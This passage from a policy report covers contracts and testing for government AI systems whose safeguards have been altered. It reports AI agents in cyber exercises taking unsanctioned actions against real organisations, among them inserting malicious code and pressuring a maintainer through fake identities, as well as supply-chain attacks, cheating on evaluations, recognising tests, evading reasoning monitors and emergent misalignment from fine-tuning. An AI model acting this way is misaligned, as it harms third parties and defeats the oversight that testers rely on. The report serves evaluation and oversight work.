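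The end of the contract creates a more serious problem, because the vendor must then permanently delete the government's data and any custom developments, including fine-tuned weights and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The rule keeps a government model from ending up with another customer, but it also destroys evidence. If a court later asked whether the altered model had invented a fact in an intelligence report, nobody could test that model with the same question. The contracting officer can avoid this by ordering the vendor to deposit a sealed copy of the model with an office outside the unit that used it.

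The notice duties work best when the vendor initiates the change. If the agency itself asks for a weaker filter, it learns nothing new from a notice to its contracting officer. The clause requires vendors to disclose modifications requested by a foreign government, but none of the published accounts mentions an equivalent duty for modifications requested by an American agency. A vendor might therefore have no duty to tell anyone outside the agency that it removed a safeguard at the agency's request.

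### The budget office's memoranda

GSA's clause falls under three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for how US agencies use and buy AI.

M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. For "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and provide human oversight. These duties apply to the agency's own use, so a developer's published tests of the base system should not be enough if the agency uses an altered version. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, where most of the known government alterations have been made.

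M-25-22, issued on the same day, covers purchases. It calls for contract terms that provide for continuing tests and monitoring and require vendors to give notice before they add new AI features. It also warns against depending on a single vendor. Such dependence affects safety as well as cost, because an agency that has no second system will hesitate to suspend the first one, even if its tests show that something is wrong.

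Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies that buy an LLM must obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, documentation such as a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report problems. They can ask for more, including information about system instructions and content filters. The memorandum is meant to make answers truthful and politically neutral, but the same documents would help an examiner find a changed safety setting if the agency asks for the versions that describe its own system.

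### The Department of War's instructions to its buyers

In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms and called for models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The deadline for adding the new language to contracts was in early July. By then, GSA had removed similar language from its own draft, so a vendor could face different terms depending on which part of the government was buying.

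The January memorandum also made it a condition of purchase that the latest models reach the department within 30 days of public release. This leaves little time for oversight. If a vendor needed two weeks to train a version for classified work and another week to install it, testers would have about nine days to compare it with the base system, write up the differences and get an official to accept them. A contract could keep the 30-day target for the base system and set a separate deadline for any altered version.

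The department issued further guidance on 20 October 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with it. One helps the office that needs the system choose transparency requirements, another lists the documents for bidders to provide, and the third contains language for the contract. John Tenaglia, who wrote the guidance memo, noted that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory but allowed the department's components to adapt the wording to each purchase.

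The guidance improves oversight in one respect, because it makes documentation part of a vendor's proposal, when an agency has more influence than it will after signing. But those documents describe the system as the vendor offers it. If the parties agree on looser filters during negotiations, or six months after delivery, the documents will be out of date unless the contract requires an update. The guidance concerns truthfulness and neutrality, and Harper's account mentions no duty to record which safeguards the department asked a vendor to remove.

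### The rule against changes without government approval

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It covers the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government with a national security role. These bodies must ensure that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system on which American personnel depend, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this through contract clauses "or other means".

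The grammar doesn't make clear whether government approval would excuse only a modification or also a shutdown. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) applies the phrase "without prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying, which is a more natural reading for a system that sometimes needs maintenance.

A vendor that can replace a model overnight can also weaken it that quickly, by mistake or under pressure from a foreign government. An analyst might then rely on a system that behaves differently from the one the department tested. Requiring approval for model changes ensures that at least one person outside the vendor knows about the change, and it gives testers a chance to examine the new version first.

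The same rule restricts a vendor that wants to put a safeguard back. Suppose a vendor runs a system with a relaxed explosives filter for an intelligence agency, and on a Friday evening it discovers a phrasing that gets the model to write complete bomb instructions. For a commercial customer, it could restore the old threshold within minutes. For the agency, doing so is probably a material modification, so the vendor has to find an official with the authority to approve it. NSPM-11 does not name that official, set a deadline for an answer or provide for emergencies, so the filter could stay relaxed all weekend if nobody answers until Monday.

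The rule also makes no exception for a vendor that wants to stop an illegal operation. If a vendor discovered that its system was profiling millions of Americans without legal authority, it would need permission from the government running the programme to switch the system off. It could complain to the agency, or end the contract if the terms allowed, but either would take time.

The drafters' fear that a tightened filter could fail a unit under attack is understandable too. A contract can deal with both dangers by recording approvals in advance:

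- The agency lists faults for which the vendor may restore a specified earlier setting at once, such as practical help with building a bomb.
- The vendor tells a duty officer at the same moment, and sends the test results within a day.
- The agency may postpone the restoration during an operation, but a senior official has to sign the postponement, which lapses after 24 hours.
- The vendor may restore only settings that the agency has already tested, so that an urgent repair does not introduce an unknown model.

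Advance approval should satisfy a rule that requires knowledge and approval, though no agency appears to have said so. The technical arrangement could also support it. If updates already need approval from the government and the cloud provider, as Anthropic says its own do, the contract would have to require both to act quickly when the vendor reports one of the listed faults.

OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War predates NSPM-11 and may conflict with it. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, and if those classifiers can block an answer, the company seems to have the capability that the department must remove under the memorandum. The parties may have amended the contract since, or may read "materially modify" narrowly.

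NSPM-11 enforces the rule by requiring agency heads, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Someone must therefore reconsider any forbidden capability a vendor keeps under a waiver when that waiver expires.

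The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets these provisions as a ban on "kill switches", with termination as the last resort. Termination is a crude remedy for an agency that depends on the system, and it does nothing for the public. The memorandum also prohibits unlawful surveillance, but it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

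NSPM-11 allows agencies to use customised AI and directs them to share it across the national security enterprise "where possible". A version approved for one agency's analysts could therefore reach another agency with different legal powers. The contract should require a new approval and a new change record for each recipient.

### The policies NSPM-11 ordered

Much of the detail was to follow within 90 or 120 days, which gives deadlines of 3 September and 3 October 2026.

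| Document | Deadline | Why an examiner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Update to the directive on autonomy in weapon systems | 3 September | OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version by date |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | It could extend duties like those in M-25-21 to the systems that memorandum leaves out |
| Classified annex | 3 September | It may contain rules that change the meaning of the public ones |
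| Review and update of procurement processes | 3 October | It may affect how much time testers get |
| Joint strategy for risk management and assurance | 3 October, for review | It is to set baseline security practices |
| Standard methods for testing and verification | 3 October, for review | They could require a test of the altered system itself |

It remains unconfirmed which of these documents the government has finished. The lack of a public copy would be weak evidence that a document is unfinished, because the annex is secret and the White House reviews the last two documents before any publication. The memorandum also provides for publishing the testing methods only "where appropriate". An examiner should ask the agency for the date and version of each document and for written confirmation of any that does not yet exist. Without the governance policy, an agency could be following the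 rule that protects its access to a system before the matching oversight rules exist.

### European and British models

The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, are instead meant to help public buyers obtain systems that comply with the EU's AI Act, so they cover risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems have a full version, and other systems have a lighter one. A buyer can audit the supplier or appoint an independent auditor, which comes closer to giving an external examiner a right to audit than anything in GSA's clause. However, the buyer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to have an audit at all.

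The European clauses are voluntary, and the parties have to attach them to an ordinary contract that covers matters such as price and liability. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but a defence ministry could still choose to adopt the clauses. They would suit an altered system reasonably well if the parties replaced the references to the Act with a description of the safeguards they had agreed to change, and gave an auditor with security clearance the right to see that description.

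British guidance relies more on the buyer's judgement. The government's 2020 Guidelines for AI procurement advise public bodies to consider explainability, continuing support and dependence on one supplier before they sign, but do not supply ready-made clauses. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is more useful for the public, because it gives departments a common form for publishing how they use an algorithmic tool, who is responsible for it and what risks they found. It has exemptions for matters such as national security, but an agency could still complete the form for an altered system and withhold only the sensitive answers.

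The American texts give the buyer more control over a running system, since GSA can test it and suspend it at short notice. The European clauses are stronger on bringing in an independent person, and the British standard is stronger on publication. An agency can include all three protections in one contract.

### Terms to put in the contract

These terms would keep an altered system open to examination. The wording is a proposal that a buyer's lawyers would need to adapt to the law governing the contract.

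- Change record: The vendor records every alteration before it takes effect, including alterations the customer requests, and attaches the record to the contract. The entry names the approvers and an expiry date. GSA's March draft came close, with a notice that described a change, its purpose and its evaluation, but it covered only part of the record. None of the American texts described above appears to require an expiry date for an alteration.
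- Access for a named external examiner: The contract identifies a person or body who may inspect the settings, read the change record and test the altered system without asking permission each time. It also names a replacement, so that neither party can end the scrutiny by objecting to one individual. The EU clauses partly provide for this through independent audits. GSA's clause gives testing rights to the government alone.
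- Notice: Whoever makes a change tells the other party and the examiner before it takes effect, or within 24 hours in an emergency. GSA's final clause requires notice to the government for several kinds of change, and NSPM-11 requires the government's approval for material ones. Neither text provides for notice to an examiner.
- Retesting: A new model, a change to training or a looser filter triggers a comparative test, and the customer does not use the new version until an official has accepted the results. GSA has the right to run tests but no stated duty to run them after each change. M-25-21 requires testing before deployment for high-impact civilian uses, and NSPM-11 requires testing of national security systems in general terms. None of them specifically calls for a comparison with the base system.
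- Log retention: The customer keeps prompts, answers and records of changed settings for a fixed period, such as two years, where the unit using the system cannot delete them. A sealed copy of the altered model survives the contract for the same period. GSA's clause requires an audit trail and preserves evidence for 90 days after a security incident. That is too short for misuse that comes to light a year later, and the deletion rule works against keeping the model.
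- Suspension: The customer can suspend the system at any time. The examiner can require a suspension if a fixed constraint has failed, and the vendor can restore a setting the parties have approved in advance. The final GSA clause contains only the customer's power. NSPM-11 makes the vendor's power depend on government approval, which is why the contract should give that approval beforehand.
- Public summary: Once a year, the customer publishes which layers it has had changed, for what general purpose, whether an examiner tested the result and when the permission ends. It marks anything it withholds as withheld. The British recording standard provides a suitable form, and M-25-21 has civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. No American text described here requires a summary of the safeguards an agency has had removed.

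## Testing the altered system before it is used

A change record lists what the vendor meant to alter. To find out what else changed, someone has to test the altered system against the base system. The customer should have the results before anyone relies on the altered system.

### Why the base system's results do not carry over

If a vendor changes only a filter threshold, earlier findings about what the model can do still hold, but findings about what reaches the user may not. If the vendor retrains the model, any earlier finding may no longer hold, even on subjects the new training data did not cover.

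Studies from 2023 showed that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that small amounts of training data can do this, even when the data is harmless.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code and then asked it about unrelated subjects. Some of its answers encouraged violence or expressed hostility to humanity, although the training examples contained neither. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. The code alone did not cause this broad effect, which largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

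The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48. The lower figure is the fairer estimate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) explains that the researchers had registered the 48 questions in advance, but picked the eight afterwards because those showed interesting behaviour.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They also trained copies on secure code, so that they could subtract any damage that fine-tuning itself might do. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the other 12, only two very large models did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one of the two. The two runs on each model differed only in their random starting point, so a vendor that repeats its training with the same data cannot assume it will get the same behaviour.

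The models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided the misalignment by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. A vendor that saves intermediate versions during training could take the same precaution.

Other researchers doubt that the effect is stable. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment, but small features of the training data, such as answer length, strongly affected how quickly the researchers could reverse it. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

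Most of these experiments used deliberately bad training data, which a vendor preparing a government version would presumably avoid. Schreiber and Goldstein mention a defence ministry that retrains a model to reduce refusals, but only as a hypothetical. A milder side effect is more likely. Schreiber and Goldstein cite research by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in one common type of model. *Safety Offset Learning* reports a side effect of training models to refuse less, which is closer still to what agencies request.

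### Changes that a standard test misses

A retrained model can pass a standard safety test and still fail when the customer uses it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the researchers added system instructions telling the model to format its answers like code, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, even though insecure code made up only 20% of the mixture. Some models still behaved this way after training on 10,000 further harmless examples.

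In that experiment, the bad behaviour appeared when the prompt resembled the training data. A vendor that retrains a model for customs work will probably use customs documents, so the agency's prompts will often resemble the training data. A general test that leaves out those documents or the agency's instructions could miss the fault.

A single safety score can also hide a change. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, which gave them 104 altered versions, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in each. They expressed every change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

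change = (altered rate − base rate) ÷ (1 − base rate)

A rise from 50% to 75% therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers also gave each altered version an overall misalignment score based on the original eight questions. Among pairs of versions with identical overall scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. Versions trained on insecure code had an average overall score of zero, yet their answers were more discriminatory by 0.18 than before. So an examiner should ask for results for each behaviour as well as the overall score.

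### Writing the tests

For the hypothetical customs agency, a panel approved a higher threshold on the explosives filter and system instructions that describe the users as cleared analysts.

The tester starts by freezing the base and altered versions. For each, the tester records a digital fingerprint of the weights file, the full text of the system instructions, the filter thresholds, the connected tools and the settings that control how much answers vary between attempts. If the vendor hosts the system, it must agree not to update anything during the test. The tester can check this roughly by repeating a few questions at the start and the end. The base version must be the one the vendor started from, because comparing the altered version with a newer public model would mix the effects of the alteration with those of an upgrade.

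Next, the vendor and the agency state the intended change precisely enough for a test to prove them wrong. For example, they could state that the altered system will summarise at least 95% of the shipping documents that the base system refuses to summarise only because of a classification marking.

Testers should use new tasks to check the intended change. The vendor wrote its instructions after seeing the agency's 200 sample tasks, so success on those is weak evidence that the system will handle others. Some new tasks should fall just outside what the change permits. For example, the altered system should summarise a report on explosives in a shipping container but refuse to explain how to assemble a device. The scorer must also check whether each answer is usable, since a system can stop refusing and still produce a useless summary.

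A larger set of tests covers everything that should stay the same, including the fixed constraints, other dangerous subjects, accuracy, bias and deception. It also covers how readily the system accepts a false claim of authority, which matters here because the new instructions tell the model to trust its users.

EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built, is a good template for this larger set. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each behaviour, and both versions receive identical prompts. The researchers leave out any behaviour with fewer than 100 suitable items left. They also measure general ability, because a less competent model may give wrong answers that look dishonest. If ability falls by more than five percentage points while bad behaviour increases, they mark the result as doubtful.

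A retrained model also needs to be compared with a control version trained on the same prompts but with good answers. Domingues and colleagues trained such controls for 12 of their 13 datasets. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, which suggests that the bad answers caused the change rather than the prompts. A vendor could make the same comparison with one extra training run.

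Scoring can also introduce errors. Schreiber and Goldstein found only moderate agreement between two AI models that scored the same answers. People should therefore check a sample of the scores without knowing which version of the system wrote each answer.

### Looking inside a retrained model

Behavioural tests cover only the questions testers thought to ask. Researchers are trying to supplement them by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If this works on other models, a vendor could test more heavily the topics where misaligned answers are most likely.

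*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* claims to have found a cause of emergent misalignment, a pattern of activations that existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked the pattern throughout training, the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had not been fine-tuned, the rate rose as high as 45.4%.

Another method is to examine the model's weights. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Fierro and Roger, who measured whether each change to the weights during training pointed in a direction associated with misalignment. This could warn a vendor before it runs any behavioural tests, but the evidence comes only from models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

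For now, these methods are most useful for choosing what to test. They are not ready to be used to decide whether a system passes. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence that misalignment leaves a stable internal trace. The methods also require access to the model's internals, which a customer or an outside examiner may not have.

### Setting the pass rule and the number of prompts

The parties should write down what counts as a pass before anyone sees the results. An agency that has waited months for a system and a vendor that has promised to deliver it will both be tempted to explain away a bad score.

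Suppose the customs agency's test includes harmful requests that fall outside the approved changes. The base system complies with 2% of them and the altered system with 5%. If the tester gave each version its own 1,000 independent prompts, the difference is 3 percentage points, and its standard error (a measure of how far chance alone might move it) is:

√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0082, or 0.82 points

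Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the tester repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

With 100 prompts for each version, the same percentages mean two failures for the original and five for the altered version. The interval for the difference is now about −2.1 to 8.1 points. The alteration might have made the system much worse or slightly better, and the test is too small to show which.

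The tester can get more out of the same number of prompts by giving identical ones to both versions. Some prompts are hard for any model, and pairing removes much of that variation. The analysis then depends on the prompts where the two versions differ. Suppose the 1,000 paired prompts produce these results:

| | Altered system refuses | Altered system complies |
|---|---|---|
| Base system refuses | 948 | 32 |
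| Base system complies | 2 | 18 |

The failure rates are still 2% and 5%. But the versions disagree on only 34 prompts, and the altered system is the worse one on 32 of them. If the alteration had no effect, the disagreements should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in ten million tests. The standard error of the difference is now:

√(32 + 2 − (32 − 2)² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0058, or 0.58 points

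That gives an interval of about 1.9 to 4.1 points. Applying the formula for independent prompts to these results would overstate the uncertainty. Pairing helps less when the two versions fail on different prompts, and it cannot make a very small test conclusive. If the altered system fails on three of 100 paired prompts that the base system handled correctly, and the reverse never happens, three disagreements are still too few to rule out chance.

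These calculations require the prompts to be independent of one another. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts give less information than single answers to 1,000 separate prompts, because a system that fails once on a prompt will often fail on it again. Using 1,000 rewordings of the same 20 requests has a similar problem. To account for repeated answers, Domingues and colleagues randomly resampled whole test items 300 times and measured how much the result varied. However, they trained each model only once per dataset, so their intervals do not show how much the results might differ after a second training run.

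A system that fails 1% of the time will still get through 300 independent trials without a failure about one time in 20, so a clean result in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate close to 1%. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even 0.1% may be too high for a fixed constraint on mass-casualty weapons if someone can keep asking.

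An altered system should pass only if the upper end of the interval is below a limit agreed in advance. If the agency will accept a rise of at most 1 percentage point, the result from 1,000 prompts is a clear failure and the result from 100 is inconclusive. Two versions that both failed 2% of the time would need about 1,500 separate prompts each to pass. Testers often make the mistake of passing a system because the difference is "not statistically significant", so the agency could get its system approved by running only 100 prompts.

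The parties also have to allow for the number of comparisons. If a tester checks 20 behaviours that have not changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% when the checks are independent. One solution is to retest any behaviour that shows an unexpected difference, using new prompts, and to fail the system only if the difference returns. The exception is a failure on a fixed constraint, which needs an investigation even if it happens once.

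Testing can stop early if the stopping rule is also fixed in advance. A tester who instead stops as soon as the result looks good will approve too many systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released a tool called optstop for deciding when to stop. According to AISI, it keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough.

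### Running both versions as the customer will use them

Testers should run the altered system with the customer's own instructions, filters, tools, languages and types of document. The base system gets the same tasks and tools but keeps its original safety settings. If the agency's system can search a customs database, testing it only with questions in a chat window misses much of what could go wrong.

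Reproducing the customer's setup can be dangerous when the system can act on its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber exercise in which the institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

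AISI discovered this through its general security monitoring because it had no real-time monitoring of the exercise itself. It is now adding such monitoring, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task has a permitted solution. In some runs, faulty instructions had made it appear that no permitted solution existed. Some agents acted the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour.

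Anthropic found four incidents in its cyber evaluations in which testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An agency's tester should therefore replace outside websites and databases with copies, block all other connections, and check that the block works before the first run.

### What the tests with classifiers off can show

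In AISI's report, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 19 actions are not 19 separate failures. The runs were also not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. A confidence interval calculated in the usual way would therefore make the difference between the two models look more certain than it is.

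AISI later built a simulation to study such attacks without touching live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people use), but GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The article does not give the number of runs, so readers cannot judge how precise the comparison is. The cyber classifiers were again off. Astra occasionally attacked other targets even after AISI rewrote the instructions to restrict the exercise to a list of local ones.

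OpenAI reported the opposite ranking. In its test, also without the safeguards used in its products, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI designed the test after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July, and gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. The two organisations used different scenarios, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A customer should be just as cautious about either ranking, because its setting will differ from those in both tests.

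A more recent test, which AISI reported in December, measured models' ability to attack a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had built the network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards disabled, Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research systems. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs and its successor in 12 out of 12. Sol failed every time. A gap this large between models is convincing even with few runs, but 11 successes out of 11 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 76%.

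The Zero Energy test had faults that favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a network error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. No security team was watching for intruders, and one Windows protection was switched off.

All these tests compare different models, each without some of its safeguards, rather than one model with and without them. They therefore do not show how many of the attacks the classifiers would have stopped. AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour it saw from Astra, but this describes what those safeguards are meant to do. An agency that wants its classifiers removed cannot use the 29.2% figure to estimate the effect.

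Domingues and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues both published tests of models before and after fine-tuning. Anthropic's cyber tests of Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, come closest to a similar comparison for the safeguards around a model. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and did not try to get round the classifiers. No independent tester appears to have published such a comparison for a government's altered system.

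### Investigating the differences

When the two versions perform differently, the tester should read the full record of the failures before attributing the difference to the alteration. A crashed tool, an ambiguous question or cheating can also produce a difference. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a better score does not always mean that a model has improved at the task.

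The tester can then change one layer at a time. The customs agency's system has new instructions and a new filter threshold, which gives four combinations:

| Instructions | Filter threshold | Harmful requests the system complied with, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20 |
| Original | Raised | 23 |
| New | Original | 46 |
| New | Raised | 50 |

In this invented result, the instructions cause most of the rise. The transcripts show that the model treats the statement that its users are cleared analysts as permission for requests unrelated to shipping documents. The vendor can leave the filter unchanged and rewrite the instructions to name the documents and tasks they cover.

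The agency cannot accept the repaired version based on its results on the old prompts, because the vendor has now seen them and may have fixed only those cases. The tester runs both versions again on new prompts and applies the original pass rule. Later updates also need a new comparison.

The agency should also estimate how often the system would fail in its own work. If its analysts sent the system one harmful request a working day that the approved changes did not cover, a 2% failure rate would mean a harmful answer about once every 50 working days, and a 5% rate about once every 20. These estimates are rough, because the test prompts may be harder or easier than the analysts' requests, but they give the official who signs the approval a better idea of the risk than a percentage does.

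### When the model recognises the test

All these results depend on the system behaving in the test as it will in use. A model may notice an invented company name or an implausible task and respond differently. AISI calls this simulation awareness and names it as the main limitation of its test on Astra. OpenAI's system card for Astra also has a section on cases where a model considers, in its written reasoning, how someone will grade it.

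A larger sample does not correct this problem. Suppose the customs agency's altered system complies with 5% of harmful requests that it takes to be real, but with none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the prompts, the tester will measure a failure rate of 2%, the same as the base system's. Using 10,000 prompts would give the tester a narrow interval around 2%, not 5%. The comparison can also go wrong if the alteration changes how often the model recognises a test, because the two versions are then no longer tested under the same conditions.

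Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. If it thinks nobody can get hurt, it may do things in a simulation that it would refuse to do elsewhere. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, so its results may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

Testers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, and report the failure rate separately for runs with such signs. This will not catch every case. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning when it instructed them to, though it says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall.

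Realistic tasks are a better precaution. The agency could take several hundred past requests from its own files, remove personal details that the test does not need, and mix in the harmful prompts in the same format and style. Someone who knows the analysts' work should then try to pick out the test prompts. If that person can easily spot them, the model may also be able to, and the tester should rewrite the prompts before running either version.

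## Giving outside examiners access to restricted systems

If a vendor and its customer run a comparative test themselves, everyone else has to trust two parties that both want the system approved. An external examiner can check their work, but how much the examiner can find out depends on the kind of access the vendor and customer allow.

### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the examiner can establish | What stays unknown |
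|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the vendor's account is complete and consistent | Whether the account is true |
| Questions to the running system | How the system answers the examiner's own prompts | Which layer produced an answer, and how the system treats prompts nobody tried |
| The system with safeguards switched off | What the model could do if the filters failed, and how much the filters block | Whether the customer's version has the same filters |
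| Internal records and staff | Who approved the alteration and which results they had seen | Anything the company hid or never wrote down |
| Weights | Whether two models are identical, and how easily further training removes refusals | Which instructions and filters surround the model in use |

Researchers argued well before the current proposals that examiners need more than a system's answers to their questions. *Attestable Audits* (2025) cites an earlier paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an examiner sees only a system's inputs and outputs.

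Companies have already let outsiders test models with some safeguards relaxed. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models for these tests. An examiner of an altered system also needs the customer's exact configuration, because that configuration may already lack some safeguards.

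*Frontier AI Auditing* combines these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels, which show how far readers can rely on an audit of a company.

- Level 1 usually takes a few weeks. The auditor questions several versions of a system, can switch its safety classifiers on and off, and otherwise accepts most of what the company says. The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000.
- Level 2 takes months and costs $1 million or more. The auditor can remove every safeguard, read samples of logs and decision records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's own tests.
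- Level 3 lasts several years. The auditor has full access to all models, including their weights, and may examine any decision.
- Level 4 adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, so that the auditor can detect deliberate deception.

In January 2026 neither Level 3 nor Level 4 was feasible yet.

A Level 2 auditor could answer most questions about a known altered system but could easily miss one that the vendor did not disclose, because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A Level 3 auditor could detect an undisclosed training run above an agreed size, but fine-tuning can weaken refusals with far less computing power, and changing a filter takes no training at all. Only the description of Level 4 lists hidden systems "with safeguards removed" among the things an auditor can detect. Until Level 4 audits exist, a senior officer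 of the vendor could sign a complete list of altered systems for the examiner, so that anyone who hid a system would also have made a false statement.

Examiners may also receive incomplete internal records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit safety group, investigated at OpenAI. They had planned to spend two days. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they needed six days over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. An examiner who gets only one visit to a secure building may have no chance to point out gaps and get the missing records.

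### Examining a secret system

An examiner without a security clearance cannot enter a classified system or read its logs, and may not even learn what the customer uses it for. The most direct solution is to clear the examiner. *Frontier AI Auditing* says Level 4 audits may need security clearances, and suggests dividing sensitive audits so that different people examine different parts. But the government grants clearances, so an agency that dislikes an examiner's questions could delay or withdraw the clearance and end the examination without breaking the contract. OpenAI promised to involve cleared safety researchers in its Department of War work, but they do not solve this problem because they work for the vendor.

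An American inspector general investigates an agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress. The office already has staff with security clearances and a legal right to the agency's records, so it can examine how analysts use a system as well as how the system behaves. However, it is less likely to employ people who can test a language model. Its independence is also limited. The defence secretary can stop an audit by the department's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told why.

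Government AI institutes have the technical skill to examine restricted systems. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two vulnerabilities that it first thought were useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A review of OpenAI's documents would probably have missed this attack.

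However, OpenAI takes part in these tests voluntarily. CAISI is also part of the US government, so it is independent of the vendor but not fully independent of an American agency that uses the system. Britain's AISI is independent of that agency, but secrecy rules and export controls could prevent its staff from accessing the system.

Examiners can write a classified report and a public summary. METR used a similar procedure for commercial secrets in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It wrote a private report for each participating developer, then published its own report after the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose. This protects real secrets, but a party that must approve every disclosure can also block embarrassing ones. For a government system, somebody outside the agency should settle disputes over redactions, and the examiners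 should state in the summary whether the redactions affect what a reader can conclude.

For most classified systems, an inspector general should lead the examination and borrow testers from an institute or a private evaluator. This combines the inspector general's legal powers with the testers' technical skill. The full report should go to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, because otherwise only the people who wanted the system can act on a bad result.

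### Protecting the customer's data

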